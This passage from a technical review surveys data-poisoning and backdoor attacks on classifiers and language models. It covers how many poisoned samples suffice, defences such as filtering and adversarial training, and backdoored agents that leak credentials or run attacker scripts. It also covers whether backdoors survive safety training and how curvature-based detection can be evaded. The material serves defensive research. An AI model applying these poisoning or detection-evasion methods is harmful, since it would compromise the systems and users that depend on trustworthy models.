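where VC is the VC dimension of H, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the probability that the attack as a whole fails. A linear classifier for 784-pixel images has 785 parameters and a VC dimension of 785. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 15,800 samples, or some 16,000, up to the constant.

The two-number spam filter shows where part of this count comes from. A filter that fits the poisoned messages perfectly gives the odd character at least enough weight to flip the most spam-like of them, so it also flips every new message that is less spam-like. The attack fails on more than 5% of new spam only if all m poisoned messages came from the less spam-like 95%, which has probability 0.95^m. With 90 samples this is below 1%, in line with ln(100)/0.05 ≈ 92. The much larger VC term accounts for classifiers that could use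 their many other weights to fit the poisoned samples without learning the trigger.

The formula gives a sufficient number of poisoned samples, but fewer may work. The number has to be large enough for every classifier with zero training error, including the one least helpful to the attacker. If the learner prefers small weights, the attacker can need far fewer poisoned samples, as the unused-direction case showed.

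The formula doesn't include the number of clean samples. The 15,800 poisoned samples would make up 21% of a training set with 60,000 clean samples but only 0.016% of one with 100 million. Needing a small number of poisoned samples is therefore different from needing a small fraction. Peinemann and colleagues list Manoj and Blum in their introduction among works that need a constant fraction, but their discussion of related work correctly describes the requirement as a constant, though possibly large, number.

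In contrast, the bound by Wang and colleagues for triggered inputs grows as 1/ρ, so it weakens as the poisoned fraction shrinks.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, prove a similar bound for correctly labelled poison. Their bound on the attack's failure rate grows as L/α, where L is the poisoned network's average loss on its training data and α is the share of target-class samples that carry the trigger. The 20 images in the checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10 were 0.4% of their class and 0.04% of all the data, so 1/α would be 250, compared with 2,500 if α were the share of all samples. Although the attack nearly always worked, an average loss of 0.01 would still give a bound of 2.5, which is uninformative because a failure rate cannot exceed 1.

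Low training loss alone can't guarantee a clean-label attack, because the training data contain no triggered samples from other classes. Yu and colleagues therefore add three conditions:

- a network trained on clean data usually misclassifies target-class images that carry the trigger;
- the added perturbation looks much the same on the target class as on other classes;
- poisoning raises the target label's probability by about as much for the trigger alone as for an image with the trigger.

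The first condition pushes the network to learn the trigger, as in the label-consistent attack. The other two let what the network learns carry over to other classes.

The theories give different answers when the amount of clean data grows tenfold:

| Theory | Poison in the guarantee | With ten times as much clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum | a fixed number | the same number |
| Wang and colleagues | a fixed fraction of all samples | ten times as many |
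| Yu and colleagues | a fixed fraction of the target class | ten times as many |
| Peinemann and colleagues | one sample | one sample, slightly more than ten times as long |

Wang and colleagues conjecture that whether an attack can succeed with a fraction of poisoned samples that shrinks toward zero as the training set grows depends on both the data and the learning algorithm. They mention a learner that takes a majority vote among the k nearest training samples. If triggered inputs lie far from all clean data, the attacker needs just over k/2 poisoned samples near them. If k is the square root of the training set's size, going from 10,000 to a million samples raises the number of poisoned samples needed from 51 to 501 but lowers their fraction from about 0.5% to 0.05%.

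Attackers mostly care about the number of poisoned samples, because they have to create and place each one. The fraction of samples that are poisoned matters more to a defender who checks samples at random. A defender who checks 1,000 samples would almost certainly find some of the 15,800 poisoned ones if they were mixed with 60,000 clean samples, but would have only about a 15% chance of finding any if they were mixed with 100 million.

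### Training that exposes the poison

The existence theorem assumes a learner that accepts any perfect fit. Manoj and Blum also study a linear learner whose weight vector can be no longer than 1/γ, where γ is the margin of the clean data. This learner must give every sample a score of at least 1 on the side of its label. The attacker's patch can be no longer than γ.

With γ = 0.1, the weight vector has length at most 10, so a patch of length 0.1 can change a score by at most 1. But a spam message has to score −1 or less and its patched version, labelled "not spam", has to score 1 or more, so the patch would need to change the score by at least 2. The training set may not contain both versions of any one message, but with enough clean and poisoned samples, a perfect fit would require both scores for some message. So no perfect fit is possible, and the poison shows up as training error.

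This takes many poisoned samples, in proportion to 1/γ², and a few could go unnoticed. The warning also helps only owners who know that the clean data allow a perfect fit, which is rare with real data.

Adversarial training allows a more general test. For each training sample, the learner looks for the permitted patch most likely to cause a mistake and trains the classifier to label the patched sample correctly. The robust loss is the share of samples for which some permitted patch still causes an error. Manoj and Blum propose minimising this loss on the whole training set, then keeping the classifier if the loss is low and rejecting the data if it is high.

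With enough clean data, a low robust loss on the whole set implies a low one on its clean part, so the classifier will rarely respond to any permitted trigger. A high loss shows that the set was tampered with, because h* has a robust loss of zero on clean data alone. For linear classifiers with 785 parameters and a 5% error, the guarantee requires about 316,000 clean samples, times a constant. An attacker can still do harm by getting a useful dataset rejected.

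Manoj and Blum tried this with a small convolutional network on MNIST. The trigger was a faint X in the top left corner, and adversarial training allowed any change of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 0 as the target digit, the results were:

| Poisoned share of the training data | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
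| Attack success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Robust training loss, adversarial training | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Clean test error, adversarial training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Results for the other nine target digits were similar. The robust loss rises by roughly the share of poisoned samples, which suggests that the adversarially trained network fails to fit them. If 0.1% of samples were poisoned, the loss would rise by only about 0.001, far less than the sampling error of 0.02 in these estimates. The loss is therefore a poor way to detect small attacks, though adversarial training may still stop them.

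The trial is a favourable case because the trigger falls within the range of changes the network was trained to resist. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because a fairly robust classifier for it is possible. They also warn that their theorem doesn't automatically cover deep networks, since VC dimension can't explain how well those networks generalise.

### Filtering and robust learning

A defender can try to delete the poisoned samples before training. Manoj and Blum prove that this is nearly the same problem as learning a classifier that resists the permitted triggers.

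If a filter removes enough poison while keeping nearly all the clean data, adversarial training on the remaining data gives a robust classifier. The theorem holds when up to a third of the original data is poison.

Conversely, a defender with an algorithm that learns a robust classifier despite the poison can use it to remove most of the poison. The defender splits the data randomly into two halves, trains a classifier on each, and uses each classifier to check the other half. A robust classifier gives a poisoned sample its true label, which conflicts with the label the attacker assigned. The defender then deletes every sample whose predicted and assigned labels differ, which removes few clean samples. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 messages are poisoned and each classifier errs on 2% of inputs. On average, the procedure deletes 980 poisoned messages and 180 clean ones, leaving 20 poisoned messages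 among 8,840.

This theorem assumes that at most a sixth of the data is poisoned and that the learning algorithm tolerates twice the actual share. The equivalence concerns how much data each task needs, and it extends to computing time only when the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with linear classifiers and suitable sets of patches. It also depends on the paper's definition of a successful filter, which is based on the result of adversarial training on the remaining data. A filter could leave a few poisoned samples, which might be enough to plant a backdoor if ordinary training follows.

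Filtering is common in practice. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes a family of defences that split a poisoned dataset into suspect and benign parts and train only on the benign part.

### What the defender has to know

The guarantees for adversarial training and filtering assume that the learner knows the set of possible patches, and that every patch in the set preserves true labels. These assumptions are plausible if the attacker can make only small changes to each pixel and the classes are far apart, but much less plausible for text. If a company trains its spam filter to withstand any one added character, the attacker might use a rare phrase instead. If the company allows for any change of 20 words, some changes will turn spam into legitimate mail. Even the true classifier would then have a high robust loss, and the company would reject clean data.

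The procedure that turns robust learning into a filter also depends on the poisoned samples being wrongly labelled. It finds them because their labels conflict with their content, so it would not remove correctly labelled poison.

Later work replaces the known set of patches with other assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues show that some assumption is unavoidable, because nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without information about the structure of the data. They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data and derive a detection algorithm with guarantees. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, but the guarantees don't hold if a natural feature is stronger.

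*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses the fact that networks tend to learn backdoored samples faster than clean ones. Its method doesn't require knowing how the poisoned samples are distributed, and it withstood ten attacks in experiments. Networks also learned stronger attacks faster, so an attacker who slows the learning of a trigger to escape this defence may weaken the backdoor, though this has not been proven.

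## Triggers in language models

The spam filter in the earlier examples only counts words and characters, so an attacker can strengthen the trigger by typing the odd character ten times instead of three. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each one. An attacker can choose the tokens but can't adjust their numbers, so the training strength r and the test strength s have no exact counterpart. The closest is the length of the trigger. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, the backdoor activated on more than 94% of triggered queries in every configuration, and more reliably when the trigger combined more words.

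The trigger doesn't have to be a word. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with triggers that included a single token, a statement of the year, phrases about Joe Biden, Gen-Z slang and any mention of a particular person. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and 90 poisoned samples gave an average success rate of about 91%. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) uses the identity of the speaker, and cites other attacks triggered by short strings scattered over a conversation or by fine-tuning the model. In *Winter Soldier*, the model learns to connect a trigger with a response even though neither appears in the training data. It learns this from other texts that make up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

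### Measuring activation inside the model

Vectors reappear inside the network. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, and the final list for the last token determines what the model writes next. Researchers pick a layer and a position in the prompt x and compute

B(x) = h(x)·d

where h(x) is the list at that point and d is a direction of length 1. Hughes and colleagues use this to measure refusal. Their d is a direction associated with refusing, so a high B(x) means that the model is treating the prompt as one to refuse.

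For example, suppose h(x) = (1, 2) for a harmful request and d = (0.6, 0.8), which gives B = 2.2. If adding a trigger changes h to (2, −1), B falls to 0.4.

The direction d corresponds to the behaviour under attack, and an unpoisoned model has it too. The learned direction u describes the trigger's effect, and one way to estimate it is to subtract average activations as described earlier. In the example, the trigger changes h by (1, −3), whose cosine with d is only −0.57, so much of the change is unrelated to refusal as measured by d.

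### The near-constant number of poisoned documents

The main evidence on how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

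The trigger was a rare string, after which the model was meant to write gibberish. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, expressed roughly as the number of equally likely options for each token. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

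In a second experiment, they resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again correlated with the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. However, models needed more poisoned samples when many of those samples were in the same batch, the group of samples that training averages over before each update. The number of separate updates may therefore matter as well as the number of samples.

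Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, gave similar results. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the language switch with a success rate above 80% from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. However, according to the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to these runs, a dataset a hundred times as large needs about a sixth more poisoned examples. They warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula.

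The linear spam filter suggests why the number of poisoned messages matters. With hinge loss and no penalty on the weights, a training step of size η on a poisoned message scoring below 1 adds ηr to the weight on the odd character, and a step on a clean message doesn't change that weight. After k poisoned messages the weight is about kηr, however many clean ones came between them. A higher learning rate should therefore reduce the number required. Souly and colleagues found that it did, although a sixteenfold increase reduced the number only from 90 to 20.

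In another of their experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and varied the clean data from about 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This is a weaker test of dilution than it appears, because they always matched each poisoned example with one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. Only the number of unrelated, harmless examples grew independently of the poison.

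*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the pretraining result concerns only gibberish output, in models far smaller than the leading ones. The result makes poisoning a more plausible threat, but it does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

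### Replications and harder behaviours

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of poisoned examples affects a backdoor in an agent, a model that acts by calling software tools. When the date in its instructions reached 2026, the agent added a call that sent the user's credentials to an outside address. In 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, they used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, even when there were so few clean examples that 750 poisoned ones would have been nearly half the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

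This supports the importance of the count, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with the same data and almost the same training loss had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

The proportion of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoors stayed hidden. Of the 36 successful backdoors trained with no more poisoned than clean examples, 31 activated on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

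In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agents run a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string in the material the agent reads, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name.

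With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model and the rare string on 10.5%. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts ran the script, so the success rate per attempt could be as low as 8% for the path trigger. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, a result from a single run. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents to make a trigger produce gibberish, and the effect was much stronger.

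More complex behaviour may therefore need more poison, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Hu and colleagues measured success after several further stages of training, while Souly and colleagues measured it immediately. The newer experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data, because every model trained on the same quantity of text. It does isolate the effect of model size, and with the path trigger, success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, which would help offset any dilution by the larger datasets they usually train on.

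The choice of which examples to poison can matter as much as their number. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports success rates from 3% to 80% in three backdoor settings on an 8-billion-parameter model, depending on which examples from the same pool were poisoned. The trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. Experiments that poison randomly chosen examples can therefore overstate how many a careful attacker needs.

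### When the fraction matters

Phantom Transfer is an attack that hides a bias in ordinary-looking training examples. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that the attack survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, they found that 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. They conclude that the percentage of poisoned examples matters, rather than the absolute number. But this one comparison could also mean that the attack had already reached its maximum effect at 2,000 poisoned examples.

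A reader of the post suggested that the results might differ from those of Souly and colleagues because the bias was supposed to appear everywhere, for instance as a constant fondness for Catholicism. On this account, every clean example trained the model against the bias, which wouldn't happen with a behavior tied to a rare trigger.

Two small regressions show the difference. Suppose that n_p poisoned samples push a weight w towards 1 and n_c clean samples push the same weight towards 0. Minimising

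n_p(1 − w)² + n_c w²

gives w = n_p/(n_p + n_c), which is exactly the poisoned fraction. If the weight belongs to a trigger that clean samples never contain, only a fixed penalty c opposes the poison. Then w = n_p/(n_p + c), and the number of clean samples has no effect.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The output contained only numbers. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these sequences never answered in German. When they added 100,000 sequences that the uninstructed model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. With the total number of sequences fixed at 30,000, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7%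 when 30% of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't reveal whether the German belongs to the name or to the number task. Let w be the weight on the task and v the weight on the trigger. The learner minimises

n_p(1 − w − v)² + (a + m n_c)w² + c v²

where a and c are penalties and m, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The solution for the trigger is

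v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + m n_c))

Clarke and colleagues assume that the name is a much weaker feature than the task, so c is much larger than a. They use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these, v is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned samples alone and rises to 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean samples are added. More clean data barely raises v further, because v approaches n_p/(n_p + c), the count-only formula above.

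The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small MNIST classifier on data that included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch added and the label changed to 7. The classifier then labelled only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 unpatched images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, while adding as many images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

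The regression can't explain why 50,000 poisoned sequences were enough in another model, Gemma, without any clean ones. It also leaves out the training algorithm, although the German backdoor never appeared when Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method.

### A solvable theory of poisoning during pretraining

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison damages a model's predictions on clean text. They measure the relative rise in perplexity,

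Δ = (perplexity after poisoning / perplexity without it) − 1

In their own pretraining runs, Δ grew roughly as ρ^a, where ρ is the poisoned fraction and a is not a whole number.

That is surprising because a smooth theory predicts a = 2. A small fraction ρ of poison shifts the trained parameters by an amount proportional to ρ, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that shift. To get a fractional exponent, Halder and colleagues assume that a few very large clean samples carry much of the useful signal, and that the learner caps the influence of any one sample at a level κ. Raising the cap preserves more of the clean signal but also lets in more poison. The best cap therefore rises as poison becomes rarer, which produces the fractional exponent.

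In the exactly solved version, each of D samples affects one of P coordinates, chosen at random. The size of a clean sample exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so a smaller q makes extreme samples more common. There are two regimes, shown here without constants.

- If P/D stays fixed while ρ becomes small, each coordinate has only a few clean samples and most have no poison. A single poisoned sample can dominate the coordinate it hits. The damage is κ^(−q) + ρκ², and with the best cap it grows as ρ^(q/(q+2)).
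- If data are so plentiful that every coordinate has many clean and poisoned samples, the poison is diluted everywhere. The damage is (κ^(−(q−1)) + ρκ)², which grows as ρ^(2−2/q) with the best cap.

For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so reducing the poison to a hundredth of its level reduces the damage to a tenth in the first regime and to a hundredth in the second.

In both regimes, the damage depends on the fraction of the dataset that is poisoned, ρ = k/D. If an attacker keeps the number of poisoned samples k constant while the dataset size D grows, ρ shrinks and so does the damage. In the first regime, k determines how many coordinates the poison spoils, but these make up a shrinking share of the total if P grows with D.

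The theory therefore doesn't explain the near-constant number of poisoned documents in the backdoor experiments, and Halder and colleagues say they do not measure attack success. Their poison falls on the same coordinates as the clean data and has to compete with it, while a rare trigger lies along a direction that the clean data barely shares. The two findings are compatible, since 250 documents could plant a backdoor and leave the perplexity of clean text almost unchanged. The link between the solvable model and real pretraining is also a hypothesis. This hypothesis treats training time as the cap, but the measured exponent drifts with both training time and model size.

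### What sets a trigger off

A backdoor can fail by missing its trigger or by activating without it. The rates vary widely:

| Trigger and model | Target behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, 4B and 8B models (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Sends out credentials | 99.6–99.9% | 0–0.6% |
| File path, 4B (Hu and colleagues) | Runs an outside script | 92.7%, in 32 attempts | At most 0.06% per attempt |
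| Mention of a person, 70B (Hughes and colleagues) | Writes negatively about that person | 100% | 0% |
| Strongest refusal backdoor, 8B (Hughes and colleagues) | Complies with harmful requests | 82% | 23% |
| Strongest refusal backdoor, 12B (Hughes and colleagues) | Complies with harmful requests | 79% | 45% |

The 12-billion-parameter model in the last row complied with nearly half of the harmful requests even when the trigger was absent.

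Text that resembles a trigger can partly activate a backdoor. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes models that learned the trigger "James Bond". The attack succeeded much less often when the two words were swapped or one was missing. Replacing "James" with "Jim" or "Bond" with "Bind" also lowered the success rate but left a notable effect, apparently because the model represents the original and replacement words similarly. In Souly and colleagues' work, one fine-tuned Llama model behaved well on all the harmful requests without a trigger, but on only 93% of those containing a phrase that looked similar to the trigger.

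Other backdoors have depended much less on exact wording. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also activated backdoors in two chat models, and that the position of the trigger in the prompt made little difference.

Backdoors with semantic triggers respond to a wider range of inputs. Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and tested them with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. The clean examples were the same requests without any trigger, so the model did not learn from them to distinguish Biden from other politicians. Examples that named other politicians, paired with normal responses, might have narrowed the trigger, as the photographs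 of other bandanas did in the face-recognition experiments.

Some attackers benefit when a trigger also works on inputs that were not in the poisoned data. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the path trigger in Hu and colleagues' agent worked on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the general pattern rather than the specific examples.

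An instruction that resembles a trigger can also have part of its effect. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on a task, with instructions that invited it, mixed with clean examples under ordinary instructions. Under the original invitation, 15.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile. Under a similar instruction that didn't mention cheating, the rate was 9.5% or 10.7%, depending on the mixture, compared with 5.0% before fine-tuning.

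### Survival through later training

The best-known early result is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned models to misbehave when a trigger was present, such as a particular year in the prompt, and found that the behaviour could survive standard safety training. It survived more often in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. The experiment did not show that a few poisoned web pages could create such a backdoor.

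Souly and colleagues found that backdoors were much less persistent. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They then trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. The backdoor's success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo after 100 such examples and almost to zero in Pythia after 2,000.

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor survived a full sequence of clean training. The path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The rare string worked on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The style of the poison also made a large difference. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule as a fact, while sample conversations that showed the behaviour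 led to 3.2%.

The opposite results may be due to differences in what the later training covered. Training a model to answer German questions in English directly counteracts a backdoor that makes it write German. The clean agent training taught the models to use tools, and probably contained little or nothing that contradicted the rule about one company's file paths. This explanation fits the theorem by Zhang and colleagues that a backdoor survives training whose updates are perpendicular to the gradients of the triggered samples. If it is right, safety training reliably removes a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger or the bad behaviour.

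### Side effects in fine-tuned models

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about some of their backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that simple fine-tuning attacks often damage a model so visibly that nobody would deploy it. Accuracy on most standard tests hardly changed, but on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it differed from clean fine-tuning by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Backdoors against refusal tended to lower the score, and those that changed the sentiment of answers raised it.

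The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak, which means getting around their safety training without the trigger. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. This made the trigger hard to recover, because an automatic search for prompts that produce harmful answers kept finding ordinary jailbreaks. Two versions of the search never found the trigger, while a method that also used the curvature of the model's internal measure of refusal found it 42% of the time.

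Hughes and colleagues tried to prevent side effects by penalising any change in the model's activations and outputs on clean prompts. Sentiment backdoors still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which stopped functioning properly. The success rate of backdoors against refusal dropped from about 39% to 9%. It seems difficult to change how these models refuse without also changing their behaviour on clean prompts, at least with this kind of fine-tuning.

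### Whether there is one learned direction

Subtracting the average activations on clean prompts from those on triggered prompts always gives some direction, so finding one doesn't show how a backdoor works. If the backdoor works through that direction, adding it to the activations on a clean prompt should produce the target behaviour, and removing it from those on a triggered prompt should stop it.

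There is some evidence that triggers shift a model's activations in a similar way. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that triggers moved the activations on harmful prompts towards those on harmless ones. But this shift can't come from each word adding its own fixed vector, because then the order of "James" and "Bond" would not matter, and it does. The network first has to recognise the phrase, which is a non-linear step, so a single direction could describe only what happens afterwards.

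The direction of the attacked behaviour does not reveal the backdoor either. The post on LessWrong compares the size of the refusal direction, layer by layer, in clean and backdoored models. The profiles were nearly the same in some models and slightly lower in others, but the difference was too small to be useful. Size is a limited measure because a direction can rotate without changing length. But the search that rewarded movement along the refusal direction did no better at finding triggers, although it found stronger jailbreaks.

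Hughes and colleagues suggest that a trigger bypasses refusal rather than merely weakening it. They measured how strongly the refusal score B depends on the weights of the last few layers, and how much changing the input alters that dependence. The Biden, Trump and Obama phrases reduced the dependence to 14–22% of its normal value, while most ordinary jailbreaks reduced it much less. A trigger and an ordinary jailbreak can therefore produce the same answer through different mechanisms.

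Backdoors for different behaviours may also have different internal structures. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens, the success rate of backdoors that stop a model from refusing requests fell from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Similar pruning weakened sentiment backdoors only about as much as it weakened the model as a whole, so those backdoors seem to be spread more widely across the network.

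Phantom Transfer tests whether poisoned data works by planting a steering vector in the model trained on it. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it writes, for example to make it favour Catholicism. Draganov and colleagues found that data from a steered model worked much less well than data from a model with a written instruction to love Catholicism, even when the steered text was openly favourable to it. If poisoned data worked by planting such a vector, the steered model's data should have been especially potent.

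That comparison involved a constant bias that needed no trigger. In a separate experiment with a trigger, the same group made models favour Catholicism more when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but they could not make models favour Reagan when a prompt mentioned Catholicism. One might expect a model that simply linked two directions to learn either version.

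## Finding the trigger or the learned direction

A company that suspects a backdoor in its spam filter can search the training data for poisoned messages, examine the filter for a direction to which it is abnormally sensitive, or check incoming mail for triggers. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) calls these dataset-level, model-level and input-level detection. They require different kinds of access:

| Search for | When | What the defender needs |
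|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples | Before training | The training data, and often a model trained on them |
| An abnormal direction | Before the model goes into use | The model's weights or gradients, and usually some clean inputs |
| A triggered input | During use | The model's outputs on altered copies of the input, and some clean inputs to set a threshold |

A customer who buys a trained filter usually can't search the training data, and one who rents it over the internet can't see the weights either.

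The filtering methods described earlier detect labels that conflict with the content, but poisoned samples can also stand out by where a model places them. CLIP, a widely used model, turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, placing each picture close to captions that fit it. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that poisoning 0.01% of CLIP's training pairs is enough for almost perfect attack success. But the poisoned pictures have far fewer close neighbours among these lists than clean pictures do, so traditional outlier detectors can find them. A search of CC3M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, also found an unintentional backdoor like the tennis ball in ImageNet.

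### Why curvature grows with the square of the effect

Poisoning makes the model's output change steeply along the learned direction, and a model-level search can use this to find the direction. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, measures this steepness with the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of the input. The loss curves upwards most sharply along the Hessian's top eigenvector, and the corresponding eigenvalue gives the curvature.

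For the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the model's output, differentiating twice gives

H = ∇f ∇fᵀ + (f(x) − y) ∇²f

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. The first part has one non-zero eigenvalue, ‖∇f‖², whose eigenvector points along ∇f.

In a linear model with weights w + a u, where u is an unused direction, the slopes are the weights and the second part of the curvature is zero, so the eigenvalue is ‖w‖² + a². A trigger of length s has the effect E = a s, so the backdoor adds a² = (E/s)² to the curvature. For a fixed trigger length, this contribution quadruples when the effect doubles.

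The same law holds for kernel regression, which Granziol uses as a model of very wide networks. It predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values, f(x) = Σ α_i K(x, x_i). Suppose the attacker places k poisoned samples at the same point z, all with label 1, and the clean samples have negligible influence there. By symmetry, all k samples get the same weight α, and the fitting equation for each is

(c + k K(z, z)) α = 1

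where c is the penalty on large weights. Their total weight is therefore S = k/(c + k K(z, z)). At a triggered input x₀, the effect is E = S K(x₀, z) and the slope is S ‖∇K(x₀, z)‖. Squaring the slope and substituting E for S gives

curvature = R E², with R = ‖∇K(x₀, z)‖² / K(x₀, z)²

The factor R depends on where the triggered input lies relative to the poison, but not on the number of poisoned samples. When k is small, the effect grows in proportion to k and the curvature grows in proportion to k².

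The signal becomes visible only when it exceeds the curvature caused by the clean data. Granziol concludes that linear models have no inherent gap between a backdoor working and becoming visible, but that conclusion depends on the length of the test trigger. For example, with ‖w‖ = 1 and a = 0.1, a trigger of length 20 raises the score by 2. Yet the squared cosine between the top eigenvector and the trigger is a²/(‖w‖² + a²), or about 0.01, so the eigenvector would point in almost the same direction as the clean model's weights.

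### The near-clone regime

With a non-linear kernel, the curvature can vanish while the effect stays large. Granziol's example is the exponential kernel, the same function as the Gaussian kernel mentioned earlier:

K(x₀, z) = exp(−δ²/(2ℓ²))

Here δ is the distance between the triggered input and the poison, and ℓ is the distance over which a sample's influence fades. Differentiating gives R = δ²/ℓ⁴. As δ shrinks, the effect approaches its maximum and the curvature goes to zero, because the poison creates a peak in the model's output that is flat at the top.

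For ℓ = 1, c = 1 and nine poisoned samples, S is 0.9, and the formulas give:

| Distance δ from the poison | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect E | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Curvature R E² | 0.30 | 0.067 | 0.0080 | 0.00008 |

Suppose the clean data cause a curvature of 0.05. At a distance of 1, the backdoor becomes visible once its effect exceeds 0.22. At a distance of 0.1, its effect would have to exceed 2.2, which is more than twice the label the model is fitting, so the backdoor never becomes visible.

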